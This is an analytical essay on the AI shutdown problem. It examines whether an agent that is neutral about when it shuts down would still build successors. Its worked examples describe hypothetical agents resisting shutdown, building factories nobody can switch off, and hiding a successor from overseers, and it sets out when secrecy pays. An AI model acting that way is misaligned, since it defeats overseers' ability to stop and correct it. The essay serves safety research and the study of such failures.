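# Whether an AI that is neutral about when it is shut down still has reason to build successors

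## How an agent can lack preferences about when it is shut down

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that people can switch off and that is otherwise good at its job. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as a small formal model of a wider worry that an AI system with the wrong goals may have reasons to stop anyone from correcting them. In the version used in *The shutdown problem*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), the agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, should neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The second requirement is difficult to meet because nearly any goal is easier to achieve for an agent that is still running. An agent able to disable its button, copy itself to another server or persuade its overseers not to shut it down will therefore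 often have a motive to do so.

An agent that always does what people want would pose no such problem, and neither would one with a reliable aversion to tampering with its button. Both may be hard to train. An agent penalised for ten known ways of blocking the button may learn to avoid those ten and still use an eleventh. Thornley proposes a weaker requirement, that the agent have no preference about when it shuts down, whatever else it wants. Such an agent may still care how the world goes once it is off, so it may have reason to leave behind a successor, meaning any agent or machine that it sets up and that can go on pursuing its goal. Whether it has such a reason depends on the exact conditions its preferences satisfy.

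### Preferences, trajectories and gaps

"Preference" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about feelings or judgements of value. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X over Y every time (deterministically), and it lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y (stochastically).

A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, a sequence of states and actions that ends only at shutdown. Its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown, and never shutting down counts as a possible length. Length depends only on when the shutdown signal arrives. If a car flattens a robot at timestep 2 and the signal arrives at timestep 5, that trajectory is as long as one in which the robot worked until timestep 5. Thornley (2025) uses this in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* to explain why a robot with no preference about shutdown can still wait for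 a gap in the traffic. An agent that is unsure what its actions will lead to chooses between lotteries, which are the agent's own probability distributions over trajectories.

An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap, and the proposal depends on the difference. Thornley's longer 2024 essay, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, illustrates indifference with two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills. If a dollar is added to either envelope, you prefer that one. A preferential gap can remain after one option is slightly improved. You may have no preference between a career as an accountant at one salary and a career as a clown at another, and still have none after one of the salaries goes up by a dollar.

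### Why complete preferences rarely leave an agent neutral

Standard decision theory assumes that preferences are complete, so an agent that lacks a preference between two options is indifferent between them, and any improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Suppose an agent makes money, and so prefers long trajectories that earn more to long ones that earn less. If it is indifferent between some short trajectory and a long one earning $2, it must prefer a long one earning $3 to the short one, and the short one to a long one earning $1. The long trajectory can therefore match the short one at no more than one amount of money. At every other amount, the agent has a preference about length and so, in the right circumstances, a reason to block the shutdown button or to get someone to press it.

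Soares and colleagues found that their model required the same exact balance. They gave an agent one utility function for the case in which nobody presses the button and another, rewarding shutdown, for the case in which somebody does. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will make sacrifices to keep the button unpressed. If the reward is too high, the agent will make sacrifices to get the button pressed, and may deliberately do harm to alarm its programmers. In their simplest setting, these incentives vanish when the reward exactly equals the utility available if nobody presses the button. Thornley's journal article extends such results to a wider class of agents and also shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence the button later. A less patient agent would sacrifice less, but an impatient agent is not very useful.

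Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Thornley's theorem describes an agent nobody has yet asked to shut down. A shutdown request should make the agent think it more likely that continuing will end badly, and if the agent cares about what people want, it may well comply. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something it found on a walk but drops it on command. This seems right as a reply to anyone who reads the theorems as a forecast of catastrophe, but it does less to undermine Thornley's use of them. An agent that cares about what people want is already partly aligned, and Thornley's proposal is a safeguard for cases where alignment has failed, such as the stock example of an agent that wants only paperclips. For that agent, the theorems identify completeness as an assumption worth dropping.

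### From POST to Neutrality

Thornley drops it with a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths. A paperclip maker of this kind prefers ten paperclips to nine if shutdown comes at timestep 5 either way. It has no preference between nine paperclips with shutdown at timestep 5 and a million with shutdown at timestep 50. An extra billion dollars would settle the choice between accountant and clown, but no number of extra paperclips would make this agent prefer one trajectory length to another. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train for this by penalising agents that repeatedly choose trajectories of the same length.

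Thornley argues that competent agents in the real world never choose between one length and another, only between lotteries over lengths. This answers the worry that an agent satisfying POST would sometimes resist shutdown because it chooses stochastically between lengths. Resisting might give a 1% chance of shutdown at timestep 1 and a 99% chance at timestep 2, and allowing shutdown might give the reverse, but both lengths are possible under either option. A competent agent has to treat both as possible, because if it ever gave a length zero probability, no evidence could raise that probability again, and the agent would accept ruinous bets against that length.

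A POST agent can have preferences between same-length lotteries, which are lotteries that give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths. Extending POST from trajectories to lotteries requires three further conditions, which Thornley expects competent agents to meet. The remaining question is which preferences the agent will have between same-length lotteries.

Thornley gives the example of a shop that offers you a free ice cream and spins a wheel to pick the flavour. For a dollar, the server will bias the wheel towards a flavour of your choice. You have no preference between any two flavours on the wheel, so you keep your dollar. The general principle is that an agent which lacks a preference between several lotteries disprefers paying to shift probability among them. Ordinary training should also encourage this behaviour. A coffee-fetching agent that bribes the barista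 to hand over the right-hand one of two identical cups is wasting its user's money, and its trainers will want to stop it.

Different lengths are like the flavours. The agent has no preference between them, so it will not pay to move probability from one to another. Thornley calls this Neutrality. Stated exactly, it applies to any lotteries X and Y such that:

1. X and Y give positive probability to all the same lengths.
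2. Given each of those lengths, the agent weakly prefers X to Y (it prefers X or is indifferent).
3. Given at least one of those lengths, the agent prefers X to Y.

The agent then deterministically chooses X over Y. How likely each length is under X, or under Y, makes no difference.

Several objections in the literature target Timestep Dominance, an older principle from the 2024 essay. Under this principle, the agent prefers X to Y if X has at least as much expected total utility as Y given shutdown at each timestep, and more given shutdown at some timestep. This is close to a special case of Neutrality, so an objection to one will usually apply to the other. Timestep Dominance assumes that the agent ranks lotteries of a single length by expected utility summed over timesteps, while Neutrality leaves that ranking open. The two works differ more in how they arrive at the principle. In 2024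 Thornley proposed training agents to satisfy Timestep Dominance directly, using POST to make that training easier, whereas the later paper derives Neutrality from POST.

### Allow and Resist

Suppose that training produces a neutral agent with a worthless goal. It wants paperclips and nothing else. The agent notices that people want to shut it down, and it can either allow this or resist. Resisting costs one paperclip at timestep 1 and makes a later shutdown much more likely. Thornley writes ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩ for a trajectory in which the agent makes one paperclip, then two more, and then shuts down. The options are:

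- **Allow:** ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.9, and ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.1.
- **Resist:** ⟨0, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.1, and ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.9.

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, because Allow gives it 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 and Resist gives it 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. A neutral agent compares the options one length at a time. Given a length of 1, Allow yields 1 paperclip and Resist yields 0. Given a length of 2, Allow yields 3 and Resist yields 2. Allow is better at both lengths, so the neutral agent deterministically allows shutdown. Resist has the higher expected total only because it makes the longer life more likely, and a neutral agent gives no weight to that.

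Thorstad compares neutral agents to a tax dodger who reasons that he will either go to jail or not, that he is better off with the money in both cases, and that he therefore shouldn't pay. This reasoning fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already answered a similar case from the decision theorist James Joyce, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Refusing is a mistake because you would rather pay and keep your windshield than save the $10 and lose the windshield. The neutral agent has no matching preference, since ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ and ⟨1, shutdown⟩ differ in length and it therefore does not prefer the first to the second.

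That means the agent isn't making a reasoning error, but the user may still lose out. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax", and it can be large. In Thornley's own example, an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can either work or steal. Working brings in $1 now and gives the agent a 99% chance of carrying on to earn another $100. Stealing brings in $2 now and gives it a 1% chance of carrying on to earn the same $100. On average, working brings in $100 and stealing brings in $3. But stealing brings in a dollar more whether the agent is shut down early or carries on, so a neutral agent steals.

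The 2024 essay argues that any shutdownable agent must accept something like this. If we relabel "work" as "disable the shutdown button" and "steal" as "get on with the job", the same payoffs describe a case in which people very much want the agent to take the second option. An agent that considers only money cannot choose correctly in both cases. Thornley proposes shutting down the agent that steals, which it will not resist, and retraining it to count theft as a loss in itself.

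### Resisting has to cost something

In Allow and Resist, resisting meant one fewer paperclip. Without that loss, neither option would have been better at any length, and Neutrality would not have ruled out resisting. So the argument needs a further condition, which Thornley calls Resisting Shutdown is Costly. For each available way of resisting, there must be an available way of allowing shutdown that gives positive probability to the same lengths, that the agent weakly prefers given each length, and that it prefers given at least one. If this condition holds, a neutral agent that never chooses an option while preferring another available one will never resist.

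Thornley thinks resisting shutdown almost always leaves a paperclip-making agent worse off by its own preferences, because the time, energy and computing power it uses to resist cannot also go into making paperclips. People can further discourage resistance, for instance by training in even a weak and patchy aversion to it. The 2024 essay proposed the stronger hypothesis that allowing shutdown is always better for the agent than resisting, with a caveat about accidents, which the later paper discusses more fully. For example, an agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site is convenient, and blocking the button would then take nothing away from making paperclips. Thornley proposes installing several separate means of shutdown, because an agent that is not trying to block them would be very unlikely to block them all at once.

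### Neutrality+

Neutrality doesn't determine which option an agent chooses when each option is better at some length. Suppose an agent looks after a user's money. It can exploit, which earns $1 at timestep 1 and nothing at timestep 2, or invest, which earns nothing at timestep 1 and $3 at timestep 2. Exploiting is better given a length of 1, and investing is better given a length of 2. An agent guided only by Neutrality might do either, which would make it a poor investor.

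Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition. Write X₁ for the lottery X given a length of 1, X₂ for X given a length of 2, and so on. Let u₁, u₂ and the rest be utility functions that represent the agent's preferences among lotteries of each single length. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser scores X as

p₁u₁(X₁) + p₂u₂(X₂) + …

where p₁ is the probability of length 1 if the agent chooses X. Neutrality+ leaves the probabilities out. If X and Y give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths, and

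u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … > u₁(Y₁) + u₂(Y₂) + …

then the agent deterministically chooses X over Y. Count one unit of utility per dollar at every length, and exploiting scores 1 + 1 = 2 while investing scores 0 + 3 = 3. The agent invests. Count paperclips the same way, and Allow scores 1 + 3 = 4 against Resist's 0 + 2 = 2, so the agent still allows shutdown.

Adding utilities across lengths only makes sense on a common scale. Thornley sets the scale with a device adapted from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The agent faces a 50–50 lottery between a short life and a long one, and an extra dollar can be added to either life. If the agent is trained to be indifferent about which life gets the dollar, a dollar counts equally at both lengths. A different point of indifference gives the lengths different weights, which behave like fixed probabilities. If a dollar in the short life counted more than twice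 as much as a dollar in the long one, the agent above would exploit. The agent differs from an expected-utility maximiser because its choices cannot change the weights. Thornley likens it to a person who is certain that nothing they do will affect their chance of dying at each moment. Such a person would still make long-term investments but would see no point in fighting for a longer life. The agent needs no false belief to act this way, and can know that it could delay its shutdown.

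The agent may still resist shutdown in a variant of Allow and Resist, where it takes surviving to timestep 2 after resisting as evidence of its own power and so expects to make 10 paperclips at that timestep. Resist is now better given a length of 2, by 10 to 3, so Neutrality no longer determines the choice. With equal weights, Neutrality+ favours resisting by 10 to 4. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer a feeble attempt. In the worked version, that attempt yields 11 paperclips given a length of 2 and raises the chance of reaching that length only from 0.1 to 0.1001. Thornley also expects it to matter more that surviving after *allowing* shutdown suggests people will let the agent get on with its work. Both replies are plausible, but they are guesses about what a future agent would infer from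 its survival, and they don't follow from the proof of Neutrality+.

### Shutdownable and corrigible

Soares and colleagues called an agent corrigible if it meets at least four demands. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage. And it preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself. They concluded that such an agent may create new agents only if those are corrigible too. For the shutdown button, they likewise required that the agent's utility function give it an incentive to build successors and subagents (agents that work on its behalf) only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands. None of the utility functions they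 examined met all their requirements.

Thornley aims only at shutdownability, meaning that the agent shuts down when people want it to. According to the journal article, corrigibility also requires the agent to repair the button, let people modify its architecture, and keep doing so as it creates subagents and modifies itself. POST, Neutrality and Neutrality+ concern the length of the agent's own trajectory, and none rules out a successor that keeps running after the agent has shut down.

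## A paperclip maker that can leave a factory running

POST leaves an agent free to care about what happens after it shuts down. It rules out preferences between trajectories of different lengths, but preferences between trajectories of the same length can be about almost anything. Suppose an agent wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, no matter when they are made. A factory that keeps running after the agent shuts down means more paperclips whether the agent lasts one timestep or two. Neutrality requires the agent to choose an option over one that is worse at every length, so a neutral agent with this goal will build the factory rather than go without it.

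### What the factory adds at each length

The numbers in this and later examples are illustrative and do not come from the literature. At timestep 1, an agent chooses between Work and Build. If it chooses Work, it makes 3 paperclips per timestep, for a total of 3 at length 1 and 6 at length 2. If it chooses Build, it makes one fewer paperclip at timestep 1 while it sets up a small factory, which makes 10 paperclips after the agent shuts down. The total is then 2 + 10 = 12 at length 1 and 5 + 10 = 15 at length 2. Build is better at both lengths, so a neutral agent deterministically chooses it, however likely each length is.

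Now suppose the agent counts only the paperclips made before it shuts down. The factory's 10 paperclips no longer count, so Build yields 2 and 5 paperclips, while Work yields 3 and 6. The neutral agent deterministically chooses Work, even though the factory is as productive as before.

The answer changes again if the factory starts sooner, at timestep 2, and adds 4 paperclips then. The agent still counts only paperclips made before shutdown, so Build yields 2 at length 1 and 5 + 4 = 9 at length 2, while Work yields 3 and 6. Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, because Work is better at the shorter length and Build at the longer one. Neutrality+ with equal weights favors Build, which scores 2 + 9 = 11 against 3 + 6 = 9 for Work.

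| What the agent counts, and when the factory produces | Work (length 1, length 2) | Build (length 1, length 2) | Neutrality | Neutrality+ with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All paperclips; 10 after shutdown | 3, 6 | 12, 15 | Requires Build | Build, 27 to 9 |
| Only paperclips made before shutdown; 10 after shutdown | 3, 6 | 2, 5 | Requires Work | Work, 9 to 7 |
| Only paperclips made before shutdown; 4 at timestep 2 | 3, 6 | 2, 9 | Leaves it open | Build, 11 to 9 |

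An agent that doesn't care what happens after it shuts down can have reason to build a successor, provided that it might still be running when the successor starts to produce results. Such a factory is an ordinary investment, and an agent that never made such investments wouldn't be much use, but the factory will still be there when the agent shuts down.

Never shutting down also counts as a length, and a competent agent gives it some positive probability. If the factory made its 10 paperclips only after its maker shut down, building it would take time and gain nothing in any trajectory without a shutdown. Suppose the wire runs out after three timesteps, so that with no shutdown Work yields 9 paperclips and Build yields 8. Build is now worse at one length, so Neutrality no longer requires it. Neutrality+ with equal weights still favours Build, by 35 (12 + 15 + 8) to 18 (3 + 6 + 9). The agent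 would decline to build only if "never" had more than nine times the combined weight of the other two lengths. However, few factories would sit idle until their maker shut down. If this one makes its 10 paperclips whether or not the agent ever shuts down, Build is better at every length and Neutrality requires it again.

In a 2026 online comment, Thornley accepts that POST alone doesn't prevent an agent from creating subagents, and writes that the agent would create them if doing so looked good enough given each possible trajectory length. Thornley adds that this may be manageable, since an agent that copies itself makes neutral copies and a neutral agent won't accept a loss to hide what it is doing.

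The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used similar reasoning earlier, in a comment on Thornley's 2024 essay. Greenblatt imagines Clippy, an agent that satisfies Timestep Dominance and cares only about the long-run number of paperclips. Clippy builds a successor with no shutdown button of its own, and Greenblatt supposes that shutting Clippy down after that makes no difference to the long-run total. Greenblatt's objection is about whether Clippy would build the successor in secret, but Greenblatt assumes that an agent with this goal would want a successor, and Thornley does not dispute that in his reply.

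### Whether the goal extends past shutdown

Whether the factory's later output counts depends on how we specify the agent's preferences between trajectories of the same length. Thornley's writings give some support to both answers.

Thornley's notation suggests that output after shutdown does not count. Building the factory and shutting down after one timestep is written ⟨2, shutdown⟩, which omits the 10 paperclips that follow. In a 2024 essay, Thornley explicitly defines the "sum-total utility" of a trajectory as the sum of its utilities before shutdown, and Timestep Dominance compares expected sums of this kind. An agent that fitted the definition exactly would turn down any factory whose benefits came only after shutdown.

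But the 2025 paper also describes the paperclip maker in words, and that description is broader. Thornley says that this agent prefers one trajectory to another of the same length if and only if the first "results in the creation of more paperclips". A factory that keeps running after the agent shuts down does result in more paperclips. The formal definition of a trajectory allows this reading too, because a trajectory is a sequence of states as well as actions, and a state can include a working factory. An agent could make 2 paperclips and then shut down next to either a working factory or an empty field. These are different trajectories of the same length, and the agent may prefer the one with the factory because of what it expects to happen next. The vectors leave out what happens after shutdown, which does no harm in examples where nothing happens afterwards.

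The 2024 definition seems best treated as a simplification, not as a prediction about what trained agents will want. The same essay says that trainers would need a way to stop agents caring about what happens after shutdown, which would be unnecessary if agents already didn't care. There is also reason to expect agents to have goals that extend past shutdown, because people want most work for the sake of what comes after it. A user reads a legal summary after the agent writes it, and spends money after the agent earns it. An agent looking after a user's bank balance should probably set up next month's rent payment even if it expects to shut down tonight. An agent trained to be good at such tasks might well come to care about results that arrive after its shutdown. The experiments by Cullen and colleagues don't settle this, because their main test of Neutrality checks whether the model will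 give something up to run a script that changes the odds of early shutdown, and the score covers only the work the model delivers before shutdown.

### Writing a will

An agent that maximises expected utility may also build successors. It differs from a neutral agent in how its decision depends on the chance of shutdown.

Suppose that building a standby machine reduces the agent's output by 1 paperclip however long the agent runs, and that the machine makes 4 paperclips, but only if the agent shuts down early. Assume that the agent counts these 4 paperclips and that building the machine doesn't change the probability of early shutdown, *p*. An expected-utility maximiser gains an average of 4*p* − 1 paperclips by building the machine, so it builds when *p* is greater than 0.25. It gains an average of 2.6 paperclips if *p* is 0.9, but would lose an average of 0.96 if *p* is 0.01, so in that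 case it doesn't build the machine.

For a neutral agent, building the machine is better by 3 if shutdown is early and worse by 1 if it is late, so Neutrality doesn't determine the choice. Under Neutrality+ with equal weights, the two figures sum to 3 − 1 = 2, so the agent builds. The probability *p* doesn't appear in this sum, so the agent builds the machine whether early shutdown is almost certain or a one-in-a-million event.

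The expected-utility maximiser can also protect its paperclips by making early shutdown less likely. Once it has disabled its shutdown button, it has little reason to build a machine that helps only after an early shutdown. It builds the machine when it expects to lose control of the button. A neutral agent never spends resources to change the odds of shutdown, and its reason to build the machine does not weaken as shutdown becomes less likely.

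The person in Thornley's comparison, who is certain that they can't affect when they die, might still pay a lawyer to write a will because they care about what happens to their children or their house afterwards. The neutral agent has the same kind of reason to build a successor, without any desire for self-preservation. The usual argument for expecting agents to resist shutdown is that staying on helps them achieve their goals. Neutrality stops the agent from acting on that reason, but the agent can still act to leave the world in a state that serves its goals.

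The comparison is imperfect, because a healthy 25-year-old may reasonably put off writing a will, while an agent with equal weights acts as though early and late shutdown were equally likely. But trainers can choose other weights, and a low weight for early shutdown encourages long-term investment. If early shutdown gets a weight of 0.1 and late shutdown 0.9, the standby machine scores 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6. The agent then won't build it even if it knows that someone is about to press the button, whereas an expected-utility maximiser with the same knowledge would.

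Choosing the weights carefully can therefore help discourage building successors that are useful only after early shutdown. It doesn't help with a factory that raises output from 3 to 12 given a length of 1 and from 6 to 15 given a length of 2, because no set of positive weights can turn a gain at every length into a loss. It may not help much with standby machines either once there are many possible lengths, because a machine that starts up whenever its maker shuts down increases output at every length except "never".

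Successors could also reduce the performance an agent loses by being neutral. Thorstad describes an agent collecting coins in a small grid, where pressing a button lets it run longer and reach more of them. A neutral agent chooses at random between the shorter and longer games, so it often leaves coins behind, and the loss grows without limit as the longer game offers more coins. A successor that gathered the remaining coins after the agent shut down would recover some of this loss without lengthening the agent's own trajectory. That is a good result if the agent is doing what its user wants. It also gives developers who want to recover the lost performance a reason to let agents care about what happens after shutdown and build things that outlast them.

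### Is this accidental resistance?

Thornley's 2025 paper discusses new agents among the exceptions to Resisting Shutdown is Costly, under the heading "Accidental resistance". The main example is a paperclip factory that happens to stand on top of the only shutdown button. Thornley considers this case fairly harmless, because the agent would have left the button alone if the button had been somewhere else.

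In the 2024 essay, Thornley gives the same example with a lemonade stand and defines resisting shutdown as *trying* to prevent someone from pressing the button. An agent that blocks the button as a byproduct of selling lemonade is therefore not resisting. Thornley proposes no specific fix in that essay, but thinks it plausible that people can set things up to prevent such accidents.

The 2025 paper then suggests that an agent might make other agents to work for it, simply because "many robot hands make light work", and that those agents might resist shutdown. Thornley replies that copies of a neutral agent would be neutral too, and leaves the case under the same heading.

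Whether "accidental" is the right word depends on why the agent builds a successor. In the factory case, Thornley's test is to imagine the button in a different place and ask whether the agent would still block it. A similar test for successors is to imagine that the agent will never shut down and ask whether it would still build them. It would still build the factory that starts producing at timestep 2, because it wants the extra paperclips while it is running. The factory's survival after shutdown is a byproduct. Extra robot hands are usually like this. The agent would not build the standby machine, because without the prospect of shutdown it would give up a paperclip and get nothing in return. It builds that machine because shutdown may come, so it would be odd to call the machine an accidental successor.

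"Resistance" is not quite the right word either. Building the standby machine doesn't delay shutdown, so an agent that builds one and still shuts down promptly when people press the button hasn't resisted by the 2024 definition. But if people pressed the button to stop the paperclip-making, the machine defeats their purpose.

This creates a difficulty for the argument that neutral agents stay shutdownable, whether or not building a successor counts as resisting shutdown. If it doesn't count, the proof that neutral agents never resist doesn't cover it. If it does count, the proof depends on the cost condition, which requires some way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for the agent at every length and better at one. In the example with 12 and 15 paperclips, the only alternative is Work, which is worse at both lengths, with 3 and 6. Resistance is usually expected to meet the condition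 because it uses resources that could otherwise make paperclips, but here those resources do make paperclips. Thornley suggests that, in practice, the cost condition excludes only agents that value resisting shutdown for its own sake. That is too optimistic if successors count as resistance, because an ordinary desire for more paperclips is enough to make the condition false.

The classification also affects the remedy. The extra means of shutdown that Thornley proposes for the factory case are a good defence against accidents, because the agent has no reason to block them. They make the agent easier to shut down, but they don't reduce the value it places on the factory it leaves behind. The agent may also have a reason to make the factory hard to stop, because its neutrality concerns only the length of its own trajectory, and a factory that runs longer makes more paperclips.

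Suppose there is an 80% chance that people will switch off an ordinary factory before it makes anything, which reduces its expected output from 10 paperclips to 2. By giving up one more paperclip, the agent can build a hardened factory that nobody can switch off. Suppose also that the agent ranks lotteries of the same length by expected paperclips, including those made after shutdown. The ordinary factory then gives it 2 + 2 = 4 given a length of 1 and 5 + 2 = 7 given a length of 2. The hardened factory gives it 1 + 10 = 11 and 4 + 10 = 14, so Neutrality requires the agent to choose the hardened factory. The agent therefore gives up a paperclip to prevent the factory's shutdown, even though it would not give one up to delay its own. People might still stop construction if they notice it in time, so it matters whether the agent also has a reason to hide what it is building.

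## A successor built in secret

Thornley generally replies to worries about what a neutral agent might do by arguing that it will misbehave openly, using few resources. Hiding a plan takes time and resources. An ordinary agent may spend them because people who discover the plan may shut it down, but a neutral agent never spends resources to make its own shutdown less likely. Thornley concludes that people can notice what the agent is doing, shut it down and retrain it. Thornley's 2026 comment on subagents relies on the same reasoning.

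Suppose an agent is building a successor and can do so openly or in secret. It may be shut down early, before the successor is ready, or late, after the successor is ready. If it is shut down early, it will have made 1 paperclip if it worked openly and none if it spent the time hiding. If it is shut down late, the successor brings the long-run total to 100 paperclips, or to 99 if the agent worked in secret. Early shutdown is 99% likely if the agent builds openly and 1% likely if it builds in secret.

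An agent that maximises expected paperclips builds in secret, because secrecy gives it 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 99 = 98.01 and openness gives it 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99. A neutral agent builds openly, because openness gives it one more paperclip at both lengths. People then stop it 99 times in 100 before the successor is ready. That is about as good a result as we could ask of an agent that wants only paperclips, but it assumes that openness doesn't harm the successor.

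### Greenblatt's Clippy

Greenblatt's example of Clippy removes that assumption. Clippy can build a successor that has no shutdown button of its own and pursues paperclips by any means. It can build this successor either in secret or in whatever way is quickest. Greenblatt stipulates that the successor is still constrained with respect to Clippy's own button, so it won't spend resources to keep Clippy running. Since secrecy takes extra effort, you might expect the quickest way to be better however long Clippy runs.

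Greenblatt argues that Clippy, an AI that wants paperclips and is neutral about when it is shut down, would still care whether people discovered its successor. People who learn of the successor will shut Clippy down and fight the successor. Clippy's neutrality makes it ignore the shutdown, but it cares about the fight because that means fewer paperclips.

Suppose the fight cuts the successor's long-run total from 100 to 40. Open building now gives 1 paperclip given early shutdown and 40 given late shutdown, while secret building still gives 0 and 99. Openness is better given early shutdown and secrecy is better given late shutdown, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Neutrality+ with equal weights favours secrecy by 99 to 41. Trainers could change the weights, but Clippy would build openly only if early shutdown had more than 59 times the weight of late shutdown, and an agent with those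 weights would hardly invest in anything.

An AI that is neutral about when it is shut down is like Thorstad's tax dodger, if we suppose that the tax dodger doesn't mind going to jail. He has no reason to hide his money to stay out of jail, but he will still hide it if the authorities would otherwise confiscate it.

Clippy hides for the successor's sake, but hiding also cuts the chance of early shutdown from 99% to 1%. Under the definitions in Thornley's 2024 essay, that reduction is probably a byproduct, like the lemonade stand on top of the button. Greenblatt accepts that this is technically right but doubts that "incidental" is a good description. The doubt seems fair, because Clippy is keeping the same fact from the same people as an agent hiding to save itself would.

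### What it means that nobody pressed the button

Thornley replied that an agent which openly does what it wants and isn't shut down has evidence that people are more willing to cooperate than it had thought, because they would have pressed the button if they objected to the successor. So if shutdown comes late, a successor built openly may face no fight. In that case the 40 becomes 100, building openly is again better by 1 at both lengths, and Neutrality requires it.

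The whole dispute is about the long-run total if Clippy builds the successor openly and is shut down late. Neutrality requires openness once that total reaches 99, and Neutrality+ with equal weights favours openness once it is above 98. Let *q* be the probability that people will leave the successor alone, given that Clippy built it openly and is still running. The total is then 100*q* + 40(1 − *q*), or 40 + 60*q*, which reaches 99 only when *q* is 59/60, or about 98%, so mildly good news about cooperation is not enough.

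The required *q* is so high partly because hiding the successor is easy and reliable in this example. If hiding it reduced output by 20 paperclips given late shutdown, secret building would yield 80, and a *q* of two-thirds would be enough. If hiding it reduced output by only 1 but people had a 30% chance of discovering the successor later and fighting it just as hard, secret building would yield 81, and a *q* of about 68% would be enough. People who want neutral agents to build openly can therefore make secrecy harder and discovery more likely, as well as increase the agent's trust in them.

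The value of *q* depends on why people might have left the button alone. Suppose Clippy starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that people would be content with the successor. Otherwise they would try to shut Clippy down, and the attempt would fail 1% of the time. The probability that Clippy survives because people are content is 0.01, and the probability that it survives because an attempt fails is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The two explanations are about equally likely, so the disputed number is about 70, and Clippy hides if it gives the lengths equal weight.

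Now suppose that only one attempt in 10,000 fails. Contentment is then about 100 times as likely an explanation for survival as a failed attempt, the number rises to 99.4, and Neutrality requires openness. A very reliable button therefore also makes survival much stronger evidence of consent. But if Clippy puts the chance of contentment at one in a million, a failed attempt is about 100 times as likely an explanation, even with this button, and the number falls back to just under 41.

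So the answer depends on the ratio of two very small probabilities. Greenblatt replied to Thornley that it is extremely unclear what the main reason for not shutting the agent down would be in situations this unlikely. Thornley later agreed that it is unclear how often such situations would favour openness.

### Beliefs about situations that never come up

Thornley intends Timestep Dominance to apply to the agent's own beliefs, so the probabilities that matter are Clippy's. Thornley argues that trainers can be confident about some of these beliefs, such as the belief that resisting shutdown uses up resources, because an agent needs them to do well in training. This argument is reasonable for beliefs about resources, but it doesn't extend to Clippy's beliefs about how people behave after they watch an AI build an unstoppable successor and leave it running. Greenblatt points out that training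 will never include a situation so improbable.

Thornley replies that an agent maximising expected utility must also, strictly speaking, consider extremely unlikely situations, and that either kind of agent can use rules of thumb instead. A neutral agent might begin with a rule of not sacrificing anything to shift probability between shutdown times, and later replace it with the exact principle.

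Errors about unlikely situations matter much less to an expected-utility maximiser than to a neutral agent. If open building leaves a 1% chance of late shutdown, raising the disputed number from 40 to 100 adds only 0.6 to the maximiser's score for openness, but it adds 60 to the score of a neutral agent with equal weights. The rule of thumb also doesn't clearly cover Clippy, because Clippy is giving something up to protect its successor, and the change in its own chance of shutdown is a side effect.

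Thornley's 2025 paper credits Greenblatt and the philosopher Christian Tarsney with suggesting cases in which an agent treats its own survival as evidence. One of the paper's replies is that such evidence matters less as the agent becomes surer of the facts, until the only consideration left is what the agent loses by resisting, which always favours allowing shutdown. This reply works for the paper's own example, in which survival matters only as evidence of the agent's power, but not for Clippy, whose loss is caused by openness. If Clippy is certain that people will fight any successor they know about, its survival is no evidence of their attitude, and the number stays at 40 however well informed Clippy becomes.

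Thornley suggests training in a weak and patchy aversion to resistance, which is enough to break a tie. But Neutrality would require openness only if Clippy's aversion to secrecy were worth at least 59 paperclips at the late length. With equal weights, and the aversion counting at both lengths, Neutrality+ would favour openness only if the aversion were worth more than 29 paperclips.

An alternative is to train the agent to be honest about what it builds. Greenblatt suggests that if trainers could get Timestep Dominance to hold in situations very different from training, they could probably get honesty to hold there too, and that honesty would also make the agent safe. Thornley thinks honesty is harder to train, because trainers can reward true reports only where they know the truth, so the agent may learn to report whatever its trainers believe. An agent that learned this would deny having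 built a secret successor, because its trainers believe there isn't one.

Thornley sees no such barrier for neutrality, because trainers who notice a gap can add the missing situations to the training, provided that the agent isn't already deceiving them. Greenblatt replies that neutrality faces a similar difficulty, since an agent could learn to be neutral about shutdown when people are in control but not about a shutdown that follows catastrophic misbehaviour. Greenblatt also asks what happens once an AI could seize vast power and people no longer understand what is going on. Neither side has shown that its preferred trait would extend far enough. Honesty has one advantage in this case, because an honest agent would tell people about the successor if they asked, and neutrality alone gives an agent no reason to do so.

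### A promise not to interfere

Greenblatt also considers whether people could settle the disputed number in advance. They would commit to a small chance of leaving the AI running no matter what it did and letting it do whatever it wanted. If an openly misbehaving agent survived almost only in these cases, Clippy could infer from its survival that nobody would fight its successor.

The probability could be quite small. Suppose that shutdown attempts fail once in 100,000 times and that people object to the successor unless they are keeping their promise. Clippy's survival must then be at least 59 times as likely to result from the promise as from a failed attempt, so a probability of about 6 in 10,000 is enough. But people would have to mean the promise, because a capable agent might well see through a bluff. About six times in 10,000, they would have to stand by while an unstoppable successor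 made paperclips.

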